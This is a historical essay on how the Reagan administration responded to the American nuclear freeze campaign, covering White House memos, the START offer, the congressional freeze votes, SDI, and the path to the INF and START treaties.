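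In the following weeks Reagan did very little new. He wrote in his memoirs that the film made him resolve to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that a nuclear war never happened. He thought the two aims went together and saw the Pershing deployment as part of both. On 24 October he wrote that his ambassador in Moscow had confirmed his view that the Soviet Union would not yet "really negotiate on arms reductions". He went ahead with the new missiles because he thought they would push it to do so. Two days after the broadcast he told reporters that the horror of nuclear war was "why we're doing what we're doing". Gizmodo concluded from the two diary entries that mention the film that Reagan thought it vindicated his tough policy. Overpeck found that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

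A slower effect is possible, but other influences become harder to rule out as time passes. On 18 November Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, briefed Reagan. Accounts of his change of mind often give a briefing on nuclear war plans as much credit as the film. Earlier that month NATO had held Able Archer, an exercise that the Soviet military may have come close to mistaking for preparations for a real attack. The historian Luc-André Brunet, in Brunet and Fryers's *Can anybody hear us?* (2023), called the film one of many factors in Reagan's change of approach and thought it an exaggeration to say that it had altered the course of the Cold War.

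Brunet's judgement fits the evidence better than Craig's. The film probably gave Reagan a vivid picture of something he already feared, and this may have made him more eager to talk to Soviet leaders when he got the chance. Showing a larger effect would require finding a decision that Reagan made differently because of the film. His diary does not contain one, and the most important decision of those weeks, to deploy the Pershings, did not change.

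The film may also have influenced the White House indirectly. Officials told The Washington Post that it could increase fears about "Reagan's hand on the nuclear trigger" if they did not respond. They expected it to change public opinion, so they prepared to talk about arms reductions and preventing war, and sent Shultz on television to do so. The public's views on arms hardly changed, but the administration had already responded.

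## How did the Reagan administration respond to the freeze?

Reagan never accepted a freeze, but from the spring of 1982 his staff worked hard to stop the campaign from winning over the public and Congress. He began to talk about preventing nuclear war in language close to the campaigners', and he made an offer on long-range weapons, probably sooner than he wanted. But he gave up almost no weapons. The MX missile survived, and the new intermediate-range missiles went to Europe as planned.

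### The White House notices the campaign

During Reagan's first year in office, officials worried more about antinuclear protesters in Europe than about those at home. The historian Santese notes in *The SDI* (2023) that the American press took the same view. West European leaders were also pressing Washington to reopen talks on intermediate-range missiles, and the administration was sharply divided over whether to do so. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner sees this early 1981 dispute as the first hint that public protest was affecting policy.

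In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its Pershing II and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s. Only the Soviet missiles had been deployed, so officials knew Moscow would refuse. According to Santese, they wanted the Soviet Union to look unwilling and Reagan to look like the peacemaker.

In June 1981 Gallup found that 72 per cent of Americans favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union not to build any more nuclear weapons. The White House did little in response until after March 1982, when Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution and national reporters began to cover the campaign. Support had hardly changed, but members of Congress were now preparing to vote on the idea.

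Officials also had spending plans at stake. The administration wanted $23.1 billion for strategic forces in the 1983 budget, and Lowenthal and Freedman calculated that a freeze would affect at least $14.47 billion of it, or 63 per cent.

In April William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote in a memo that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". Maar, who found the memo in Reagan's presidential library, says that Clark's staff were following events such as Ground Zero Week and that Clark did not want activists to know. On 16 April another White House aide, Red Cavaney, sent a longer memo to Michael Deaver, one of Reagan's closest advisers. Cavaney expected large demonstrations that summer and thought the freeze was likely to crowd out every public issue except jobs. He doubted that the White House could "totally neutralize"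 it. He advised against mocking people whose support might rest on moral conviction, and proposed working through the press and friendly research institutes.

Cavaney was right about the demonstrations and jobs. But he overestimated how many other issues the freeze would displace, since only 3 per cent of Americans named war as the country's main problem that October.

James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, wanted to go further, though only in what the administration said. He argued that it could not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted "freeze language", and that doing so would "win the propaganda battle".

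Clark helped set up a committee, the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group, to coordinate the response across departments. In late May the communications director, David Gergen, reported on a similar group, possibly the same one, that he chaired with Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane. Santese found that Clark's group hoped to persuade frightened Americans, before they became activists, that Reagan's policies were the best way to reduce the danger of war.

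### Reagan's new language and the START proposal

Reagan gave a radio address on 17 April (Reagan Library, 1982), the day after Cavaney's memo and the day before Ground Zero Week began. He said that nobody could win a nuclear war and told those protesting against one, "I'm with you." He said a freeze would be fine if the United States and the Soviet Union were equal in strategic strength, but that they were not. He also hoped that relations between them might "one day" no longer depend on nuclear deterrence.

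By then Reagan had also endorsed a rival to the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution. Written by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, it called for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels" and would have let both countries keep building while they negotiated the reductions. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that after Reagan's endorsement, the argument was less about whether to freeze than about whether to do so before or after making cuts. A voter who heard only that the president favoured reductions followed by a freeze could easily have missed how much this differed from Forsberg's proposal.

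Reagan announced his START proposal at Eureka College on 9 May. In the first phase, each side would cut its ballistic missile warheads to an equal number at least a third below current levels, and no more than half of the remaining warheads could be on land. Limits on throw-weight would follow in a second phase.

The limit on land-based warheads fell mainly on the Soviet Union, which relied more heavily on land-based missiles. For example, a country with 7,500 missile warheads would have to cut to 5,000, with no more than 2,500 on land. If three-quarters of its warheads were on land, it would have to scrap more than half of those, whereas if only a quarter were, it could keep them all and make its cuts at sea. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who wrote that most observers saw both START and the zero option as attempts to stall arms control.

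There is fairly good evidence that the freeze campaign hastened the offer. Santese shows that the speech put into effect what Clark's group had discussed at its first meeting. She also quotes a March memo to Clark in which the government's arms control agency discussed treating the start of the talks as "a normal incident in the process of Government". Officials would have had little need to discuss this unless they feared that starting the talks would look like a concession.

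Some Republicans were impatient too. TIME's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* described Charles Mathias, a usually quiet Republican senator, slamming his hands on the table and telling officials that they had produced nothing on arms control in 467 days. Counting from Reagan's inauguration, he said this about a week before the Eureka speech.

In December the Congressional Research Service (1982) judged that the European and American movements together had played "a significant part" in moving the administration from studying arms control to negotiating. The Europeans probably deserve most of the credit for the November 1981 offer, because the American campaign was still small then. Reagan also promised talks on long-range weapons that month, so the freeze campaign affected the timing of those talks more than whether they would happen. It had much less effect on the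 terms, which required the deepest cuts where the Soviet Union was strongest.

### Catholics, evangelicals and the charge of Soviet manipulation

The White House worried especially about religious voters. Thomas Melady, a Catholic academic in the Education Department, warned in April 1982 that Reagan's opponents were trying to set him against the Pope and the Church over nuclear weapons. Reagan spoke to a Catholic audience in Hartford that August and called the freeze campaigners' ideas "obsolete". The audience applauded loudly for his remarks on abortion and school prayer, but only mildly for his defense of nuclear deterrence.

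At a meeting in November, 276 American bishops debated a draft letter that condemned the arms race and rejected talk of winnable nuclear wars. The administration replied that the letter agreed with its own policy. In an unsigned memo that circulated in December, someone proposed responding more bluntly, by talking about abortion to divide the bishops from their supporters.

Reagan also accused the movement's organisers of having help from Moscow. At a press conference on 11 November, nine days after the state votes, he said that foreign agents had helped to "instigate" and "create" the movement, although he thought nearly everyone in it was sincere. Forsberg answered him in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. She thought his main source was a Reader's Digest article, and she disputed its three specific allegations:

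- The article tied the campaign's founding to a speech by Brezhnev in early 1981. But Forsberg had published the Call the previous April, and planning for the campaign's first conference began that September.
- Two Soviet visitors attended the conference. The organisers had invited them to say publicly how Moscow might respond to a freeze, and they were unenthusiastic and urged the Americans to ratify SALT II instead.
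- A leading campaigner had been at the first meeting of a pro-Soviet group, the US Peace Council. Forsberg said he had stayed two hours, to make sure that his organisation was not involved.

Clark looked for evidence to support the president. His memo of 8 January 1983, in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, consists mostly of testimony to Congress by Edward O'Malley, the FBI's assistant director for intelligence. O'Malley said that American Communists and members of Soviet front organisations had helped plan the June march in New York, and that KGB officers had asked contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings and hand out leaflets. But he also said, "I would not attribute the large turnout" to these groups. Clark included that sentence but still told Reagan that the testimony "directly supports your statement". The testimony supported a claim that Soviet-backed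 groups had joined in the movement, but O'Malley gave no evidence that they had created it.

The December poll for TIME gives some idea of how well such arguments worked. Yankelovich, Skelly & White telephoned 1,019 registered voters, and 39 per cent agreed that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders. Only 32 per cent saw the campaign as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 per cent in June, while 54 per cent thought it mostly involved habitual protesters. The margin of error for comparing two of these polls was 4.5 points, so the six-point fall may be real but is not much larger than chance could produce.

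Reagan had more success on military strength. Since October the share who thought he could cut his defence budget without endangering the country had fallen from 66 to 56 per cent, and fewer people believed that the United States had enough nuclear weapons. But the share who believed he could deal effectively with the Soviet Union had also slipped, from 30 to 25 per cent. He seems to have persuaded some people to distrust the campaigners and worry more about American strength, but not to trust him more. About 72 per cent of Americans still favoured a freeze the following May.

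In March 1983, Reagan told the National Association of Evangelicals that he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires". He called the Soviet Union an evil empire in the same speech.

### The votes in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 28 to 8 in June 1982. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had already voted 12 to 5 for a text that praised START and did not mention a freeze, so both sides concentrated on the House.

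The administration briefed its allies before the vote. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (8 of 16)* contains a clearance list for a briefing on 30 July by Eugene Rostow, the head of the arms control agency. The list included officers of veterans' and service associations, Phyllis Schlafly's Eagle Forum, Young Americans for Freedom and Jeffrey Barlow of the Heritage Foundation. It also included two Republican congressmen, William Broomfield and William Carney. Carney had introduced the House version of the Jackson–Warner resolution. According to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982), Broomfield sponsored the substitute text that defeated the immediate freeze.

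On 5 August the House adopted Broomfield's substitute by 204 votes to 202. If one member had switched sides, it would have failed on a tie. The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125, endorsing deep cuts to equal levels followed by a freeze, the order Reagan favored.

The White House also campaigned in the states that were voting on a freeze. Elizabeth Dole, who ran its Office of Public Liaison, created a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort", with calls to the governor, visiting speakers and newspaper articles. Wisconsin and most of the other states approved their measures anyway.

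After those elections the freeze had more supporters in the House. NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported that in the March 1983 debate members rejected attempts to exempt Reagan's build-up from a freeze or to make a freeze merely an option. Opponents then delayed the final vote with more amendments. A letter of 21 March in the Reagan Library congratulates a counter-freeze campaigner on "stopping the Nuclear Freeze movement in its tracks", but the House passed the resolution on 4 May by 278 to 149.

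The final resolution asked negotiators to pursue a freeze "consistent with maintaining equal overall nuclear capabilities" and did not cover submarines, according to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983). The submarine exception was small, since Forsberg had been willing to let each side replace worn-out submarines. The language about equality was more useful to opponents, because Reagan denied that the two sides were equal.

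The most important change was an amendment by Representative Elliott Levitas. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that, under the amendment, a freeze would lapse if the two countries did not follow it with reductions within a specified time. Forsberg had meant the halt to be valuable in itself, even if negotiations on reductions dragged on. The amendment would let either country wait for those negotiations to fail and then resume building weapons.

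The resolution left the superpowers to decide "when and how" to freeze, and Maar, citing the activist and scholar David Cortright, says it therefore fell short of activists' hopes. That phrase was already in the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution of March 1982, so some of the vagueness came from the freeze's sponsors. They probably included it because a negotiated freeze could not start until the negotiators agreed on how it would work.

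Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment in a 1983 statement archived by the Reagan Library. He called the resolution "greatly improved" but said he could not "responsibly support" it, according to Papers Past's *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan*. The resolution was non-binding, and he would almost certainly have vetoed it. The 278 House votes for it were seven short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if the same members voted again. No veto was needed, because on 31 October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a freeze amendment by Kennedy, as Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1983) records.

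### Money for the MX

In December 1982 both houses of Congress withheld the money to manufacture the first five MX missiles until the administration produced an acceptable plan for basing them. Cockburn and Ridgeway wrote in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983) that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons programme, and they credited the freeze movement with stimulating the rebellion.

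The freeze probably made it easier for members of Congress to vote against Reagan, but the MX missile had problems of its own. Nobody had found a convincing way to protect it from a Soviet attack. Carter's plan to move the missiles around had failed, and so had Weinberger's plan to pack their silos closely together. In March 1982, a Senate armed services subcommittee voted 9 to 0 to withhold production money until the administration chose a basing plan. Lowenthal and Freedman described that opposition as unrelated to the freeze. Senators who wanted the missile but thought it too exposed had reason to vote the way campaigners against it wanted.

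Reagan defended the MX missile on television on 22 November 1982, using charts to argue that only the Soviet Union had been racing to build up arms (transcript, Reagan Library, 1982). In TIME's poll two weeks later, 51 per cent opposed producing the MX and 35 per cent supported it. Yet in May 1983, a week after the House passed the freeze resolution, Congress authorised money for the missile.

Maar concludes that members were committed to a freeze only in words, which was surely true of some. But a member could vote for both a freeze and MX funding without contradicting himself, because a bilateral freeze did not require the United States to stop anything until the Soviet Union agreed to stop too. Reagan argued that new weapons would give Moscow a reason to agree. The requirement that both sides stop also made a freeze so popular.

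### Was SDI meant to defeat the freeze?

Reagan announced SDI on 23 March 1983, one week after the House began debating the freeze. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and spoke of eliminating them.

Some supporters of missile defence saw it as a way to beat the campaign. The physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that the technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation predicted in Conservative Digest that a satellite-based defence would turn the movement "inside out". Santese sees the speech as part of the peace offensive that Clark's group had planned, and notes that Reagan also had the coming MX vote to think about. She draws on the writer Frances FitzGerald, who regards SDI as largely a rhetorical device for dealing with domestic problems.

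Reagan gave a different account. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), he credited his advisers, particularly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with pressing the case against relying on retaliation alone. He had also expressed hope of moving beyond deterrence in his April 1982 address. The announcement surprised Secretary of State George Shultz and some of Reagan's own advisers. If a public relations committee had planned the speech for months, it would probably have prepared them for it.

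Teller's letter shows that Reagan heard the political argument, but not that it persuaded him. The freeze debate may well have influenced when he announced SDI and some of the language he used, but there is less reason to think that the campaign gave him the idea. The announcement did not stop the House from passing the freeze resolution six weeks later.

The polls on SDI are also hard to read as a defeat for the freeze. *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) reviewed 46 national polls from May 1981 to November 1985. In some, a majority opposed a space-based defence, while in others as many as 75 per cent supported building a defence against missiles. People tended to support defence in general but oppose it when the question stressed the cost or mentioned nuclear weapons.

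Part of the reason may be that few people knew much about missile defence. Around 70 per cent had heard of it, but no more than a quarter were following the debate closely, and about 75 per cent wrongly believed that the country already had a fairly effective defence. A substantial majority wanted to negotiate limits on SDI with the Soviet Union. People also believed that SDI would both encourage Moscow to negotiate and speed up the arms race. Graham chose not to reduce these answers to a single attitude.

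Maar argues that the campaign could not recover from SDI, and says that popular support for a freeze began to wane after the Korean airliner incident of September 1983. But Fiske's 1986 review still put support for a freeze at 77 per cent. SDI did more damage to the campaign's ability to organise than to public support. The campaign's leaders found it hard to rouse people against a research project that might not produce anything for years, and they held no major public events against it in 1983. Pollsters also began asking about SDI instead of a freeze, and Gallup asked its last freeze question in September 1984.

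### Why did Reagan change his tone in January 1984?

In a speech in January 1984, Reagan imagined an American couple, Jim and Sally, sharing a room with a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya. He asked whether they would argue about their governments or talk about their children and jobs. In his State of the Union address that month, he repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Reagan on Nuclear War*.

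Maar argues that the antinuclear movement forced a reluctant administration to change course or face electoral trouble. Wittner, Cortright and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also argue that protest influenced American arms control policy. Other historians give more weight to Reagan himself. In Paul Lettow's account, Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal*, emphasises his alarm at events in autumn 1983, including the shooting down of the airliner, the Able Archer exercise and a briefing on the country's nuclear war plans.

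Reagan's April 1982 address fits both accounts. He said he wanted to move beyond nuclear deterrence, but he said it just as the freeze was becoming a political problem. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, accepts that Reagan sympathised with the movement's final goal of a world without nuclear weapons, but argues that the White House was preoccupied with the politics of the freeze and did not seriously debate it as a policy.

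Public pressure explains what the administration did in 1982 better than what it did in 1984. By January 1984 the campaign had been pressing Reagan for almost two years, and the Senate had just rejected a freeze. The pressure had also led to some of his harshest language, since he gave the evil empire speech partly to turn evangelicals against the campaign. The war scares were recent, which supports Fischer's account. But the presidential election was also ten months away, and after *The Day After* officials had again chosen to present Reagan as the man to prevent a nuclear war.

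The files that Maar used could exaggerate the effect of public pressure. Many of the memos came from people such as Cavaney, Gergen and Dole, whose public relations jobs required them to focus on what voters thought. Notes by the people who drafted the January speech, or records of what Reagan asked them for, would be better evidence of how much public pressure mattered.

Maar also quotes Reagan's inaugural address of January 1985, which called for the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons, as a sign of how far the movement's ideas had spread. The speech may be better evidence for Lettow's view, because Reagan could not run again and had less need to please voters. Maar would reply that Reagan's private beliefs had not produced much policy before 1984. He cites the journalist Lou Cannon, who thought Reagan was content to be "a performer rather than a policymaker" on nuclear diplomacy and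 left the details to advisers who hated arms control. Reagan's beliefs probably explain why he was so comfortable talking about peace, and the campaign gave those advisers a reason to let him do it.

It was also much easier for the administration to change its language than its weapons. The White House put the cost of its strategic programme for 1982 to 1987 at $180.2 billion, and the largest visible setback before 1984 was a delay of about five months in funding for the MX missile. In Europe, Reagan deployed the Pershing IIs and cruise missiles despite huge demonstrations against them. Macmillan's chapter on the campaign argues that it forced policymakers to adopt a "less frontal approach" to the Cold War, but that its moderation made it easy to co-opt. On this view, campaigners might have won more if they had been willing to use direct action. But direct action might also have lost them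 the voters in Republican towns who had made the freeze hard to ignore.

### How much influence does a majority usually have?

In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) studied the influence of public opinion over a longer period. He compared more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988 with government decisions on four initiatives from before the freeze: the plan for international control of atomic energy after 1945, the limited test ban of 1963, the talks that led to the treaty on missile defences and SALT I, and SALT II. He concluded that opinion mattered at every stage, from setting the agenda to carrying out an agreement, and that its influence depended heavily on the size of the majority.

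| Share of the public in favour | Effect on policy, according to Graham |
| --- | --- |
| Under 50% | Rarely influences decisions |
| 50–59% | A popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening |
| 60–69% | Influences policy even against powerful officials |
| 70–79% | Leads the government to act and deters opponents from resisting |
| 80% or more | Sweeps away all political opposition |

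The freeze does not fit this scale very well. According to the scale, support of about 72 per cent should have led the government to pursue a freeze and kept opponents quiet. Instead, Reagan publicly fought the freeze for years and won re-election. The scale fits better if we use the 30 per cent who would accept a freeze that left the Soviet Union ahead, since Graham would expect so small a share to have little effect. But if researchers can choose the wording of the poll question after they know the outcome, they can make the scale fit almost anything.

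Reagan's concessions offer a better way to reconcile them. Three-quarters of the public wanted arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, and he did open talks. Graham also found that people knew and cared roughly twice as much about nuclear weapons as about arms control negotiations or agreements. Many voters would have noticed that Reagan was negotiating, but far fewer would have known that his START offer required the Soviet Union to scrap much of its land-based missile force, or asked whether he expected Moscow to accept.

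## Why did the superpowers agree to cut nuclear weapons after 1985?

The superpowers agreed mainly because Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in the Soviet Union in March 1985, accepted terms that his predecessors had refused. He and Reagan both wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. Western protesters had helped earlier by pushing Reagan towards the 1981 offer that later became the INF Treaty. There is much less evidence that they brought about the treaties, and the American freeze campaign had faded years before the first one.

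### The protests that did not stop the missiles

Western Europe provides the strongest evidence against the view that public pressure changed nuclear policy. About 400,000 people demonstrated in Amsterdam in 1981, and 550,000 in The Hague on 29 October 1983. As a share of the population, the march in The Hague was more than eight times as large as the one in Central Park. The first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany 25 days later. Dutch campaigners also collected 3.75 million signatures against American cruise missiles, from about a quarter of the country, but their government had already agreed to take the missiles when it received the petition.

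Geiger reports in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, counted deploying the missiles despite the protests among his greatest political successes. Kohl said this with hindsight, after the missiles had been removed and Germany had reunited, but he clearly did not think the protests had forced him to act.

The protesters failed to keep NATO's new missiles out, but they helped produce NATO's offer not to deploy them, and both sides later scrapped their missiles on those terms. According to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), European governments had pressed Washington to negotiate, partly because of the demonstrations, and West Germany had pushed for a "zero option" all along. A German language society made *Nullösung*, or "zero solution", its word of the year for 1981.

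### How the zero option became a treaty

In November 1981, Reagan offered to trade the planned missiles for the Soviet ones. Officials expected Moscow to refuse, and the Pentagon's hardliners supported the offer. Reagan himself may have been more serious. In chapters of the volume edited by Gassert and colleagues, Beth Fischer and Ronald Granieri argue that the offer fitted his long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did refuse, and its delegation walked out of the talks two years later.

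Gorbachev began by halting Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said the halt would last until the end of the year and invited the United States to join it. Reagan declined because his administration wanted to keep developing new types of weapon. Gorbachev extended the halt anyway, and it lasted until February 1987.

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, where they jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Common Dreams later recalled. Reagan had already used the line in speeches, and it committed neither country to anything, but Gorbachev left convinced that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

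Two months later, Gorbachev proposed that every country give up nuclear weapons by 2000. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the plan to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and the Soviet General Staff. Its drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and that if they accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and troops. Much like the zero option of 1981, the plan was a popular proposal that its drafters expected the other side to reject. But Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and according to his spokesman and biographer, Andrei Grachev, adopting it let him trap the generals into supporting deep cuts.

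Gorbachev believed that Washington had dismissed the plan as propaganda. The National Security Archive (2016), a research group at George Washington University, found that many American officials did dismiss it, but that Reagan welcomed it. He wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". But America's allies and the Pentagon resisted, and Reagan's formal reply in February took up only the intermediate-range missiles.

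At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He also dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French weapons. In the final hours Reagan proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons.

Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The United States proposed that for five years both sides do only the research, development and testing that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed, according to the official record quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Nuclear Disarmament* (2011). Gorbachev insisted on keeping all testing inside laboratories. Neither gave way, and the summit ended without an agreement. The National Security Archive concluded from both sides' records that abolition would have required more trust than either had yet developed.

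Gorbachev had offered his terms at Reykjavik as a single package, so the argument over SDI held up everything else. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately. In April he agreed to include the SS-23, or Oka, a concession that was even less popular at home. The Soviet military had tested this new missile only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Gorbachev and his foreign minister kept Akhromeyev out of the room until they had agreed to this, and the defence minister, Sergey Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane near Red Square, which gave Gorbachev a reason to replace Sokolov.

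NATO's foreign ministers approved the terms that summer, according to the State Department history *Milestones*, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December. By then Moscow was asking for more inspection than Washington would accept. In March the Soviets had proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", and the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) records that they made most of the boldest proposals that year. Four years earlier, most Americans had doubted Moscow would allow any on-site inspection.

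Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush did not sign START until July 1991. The treaty cut long-range warheads by about half, according to *Citizen Scientist*, a long interview with the American physicist Frank von Hippel (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019). Common Dreams puts the cut at roughly 80 per cent, but that probably includes later reductions, because the two sides had been negotiating over a 50 per cent cut since 1986.

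### What a freeze would have stopped and what the treaties removed

| | Forsberg's freeze | The treaties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear tests | Both countries stop | Neither treaty covered tests |
| Plutonium and uranium for weapons | Both stop producing them | Neither treaty covered production |
| Warheads | Both stop making new ones and keep the old | Both could go on making them, and could keep those from scrapped INF missiles |
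| Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Both stop adding to them | Both eliminated all of them: 1,846 Soviet and 846 American |
| Long-range weapons | Both stop adding new ones | START cut the warheads by about half |
| Shorter-range nuclear missiles on ships and aircraft | Both stop adding to them | The INF Treaty did not cover them |

The treaties removed existing weapons but allowed production to continue, so they hardly overlap with the freeze, which would have ended production and left existing weapons in place. Gassert and colleagues put the 2,692 missiles covered by the INF Treaty at only 3 to 4 per cent of the two arsenals. They also cite a 1990 report that the Pershing II's warheads were about to return to Europe as bombs.

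A freeze in 1982 would probably have prevented more weapons than the INF Treaty destroyed. Forsberg counted 20,000 weapons that the superpowers still planned to build, and the Soviet stockpile did not peak until about 1985, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). But the INF Treaty better suited conditional supporters' concern for fairness, because it left neither side with any intermediate-range missiles, while a freeze in 1982 would have preserved the Soviet lead.

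The United States eventually adopted one part of the freeze, a halt to testing. In August 1986 the House voted to stop tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the halt became law that October. Mark Hatfield, whose amendment to SALT II had given Kehler his ballot question, was among the senators who got it passed.

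### Did American strength force the Soviet Union to deal?

The Pershing II is the best evidence that the American buildup helped. Soviet leaders feared that the missile could destroy their command posts within minutes, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple" when preparing for Reykjavik. To get rid of it and the cruise missiles, he gave up more than two missiles for every American one. Moscow had refused to trade its SS-20s for American missiles that had not yet been deployed. If the European protesters had stopped the deployments in 1983, Gorbachev would have had less reason to sign the treaty.

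But the deployments did not bring a deal in 1983 or 1984. Anatoly Dobrynin, Moscow's ambassador in Washington, thought "Reagan's belligerence backfired" because it made the Soviet government prepare for a long confrontation.

The case that SDI led to the cuts is weaker. Savranskaya and Blanton found that Gorbachev and his closest advisers had largely stopped fearing it by early 1987, and that this made it easier for him to separate the INF talks from the other arms negotiations. If fear of SDI had been driving him towards an agreement, he should have been keener to sign one while he was still afraid, but at Reykjavik that fear helped prevent one. SDI may have made him more eager to start negotiating, but it delayed an agreement.

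### Soviet money and Gorbachev's ideas

Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. In January 1986 his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that the country needed to be freed from that burden if it was to revive. Economic strain explains well why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race in general. It doesn't explain the INF Treaty very well, because scrapping 3 or 4 per cent of the weapons could not save much, and the Oka missiles were expensive to destroy. It also doesn't explain why earlier Soviet leaders, who faced many of the same problems, didn't make similar concessions.

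Gorbachev's thinking explains the concessions better. He accepted a much larger cut than the Americans did and overruled his generals to do it, and it's hard to imagine Brezhnev doing either. It's difficult to trace where his thinking came from, since he had little experience of arms control before taking office and learned a good deal about it there.

Part of the reason was that Soviet military planners had begun to doubt they could win a nuclear war, years before anyone proposed the freeze. Their war plans assumed that troops could advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. The doubts arose from General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972, which found that troops could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. The planners could not admit these doubts publicly, because Communist doctrine required them to plan for victory.

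### The scientists

Gorbachev also heard from scientists who were in touch with Western campaigners. The most important was Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had developed powerful lasers and helped review Soviet ideas for missile defence. Senator Kennedy, the freeze's leading sponsor, invited Velikhov to testify at a Senate forum on nuclear winter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. He and another physicist, Roald Sagdeev, told the leadership that SDI would not work and that the Soviet Union could defeat it cheaply.

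Their most striking project was to check whether the Soviet Union had really stopped testing. The Reagan administration had suggested that it might be cheating with small explosions. In July 1986 American seismologists working for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, began setting up instruments around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Critics of a test ban had argued that a country could hide an explosion behind an earthquake, but filtering out the low frequencies, where an earthquake's signal is strongest, makes a small explosion visible. Norwegian instruments had detected a half-kiloton Soviet test this way in 1979.

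When Gorbachev had second thoughts because hardliners in the Politburo objected to letting in foreigners, Velikhov told him, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Von Hippel heard the story from Velikhov, so it may be embellished.

Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that such contacts were at times crucial in encouraging moderate rather than hardline Soviet responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. He worked in Russian archives and interviewed activists and officials on both sides. The archives were not as full as he would have liked, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Lawrence Wittner goes further and credits the wider antinuclear movement with shaping Gorbachev's outlook.

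Some cases are hard to judge. On 11 February 1987, von Hippel and a colleague discussed SDI with Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had just let return from exile. Three days later Sakharov publicly urged the Soviet leadership to stop letting SDI block cuts in long-range weapons, and within two weeks the Politburo had separated the INF talks from the other arms negotiations. The KGB had bugged the meeting and sent Gorbachev a transcript, on which somebody, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages that were mostly facts about the balance of forces.

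The writer Frances FitzGerald credits Sakharov's speech with breaking up the package. Savranskaya and Blanton give more credit to a memo of 25 February by Alexander Yakovlev, another of Gorbachev's advisers. Their explanation is probably the better one, because the Politburo acted on the memo the next day.

Ideas also went both ways between the Soviet Union and the West. In October 1987, von Hippel and three West Europeans wrote to Gorbachev proposing equal, much lower limits on tanks and other offensive weapons in Europe. Gorbachev answered within about a month that this was very close to his own view, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces followed almost the same design. But Soviet analysts were already arguing for something similar, and von Hippel thinks one of them may have given him the idea to write the letter.

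The scientists knew a lot that others did not, but they were also describing their own achievements. They had influence because Gorbachev wanted to hear from them, so their success is weak evidence about whether mass protest could have swayed a less receptive leader.

### Reagan's convictions

Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons helps explain why he accepted Gorbachev's offers even though many of his officials and allies objected. Fischer, who once argued that Reagan changed course in 1983 and 1984, now sees him as consistent from the start. She thinks he built up American forces to get the Soviet Union to negotiate.

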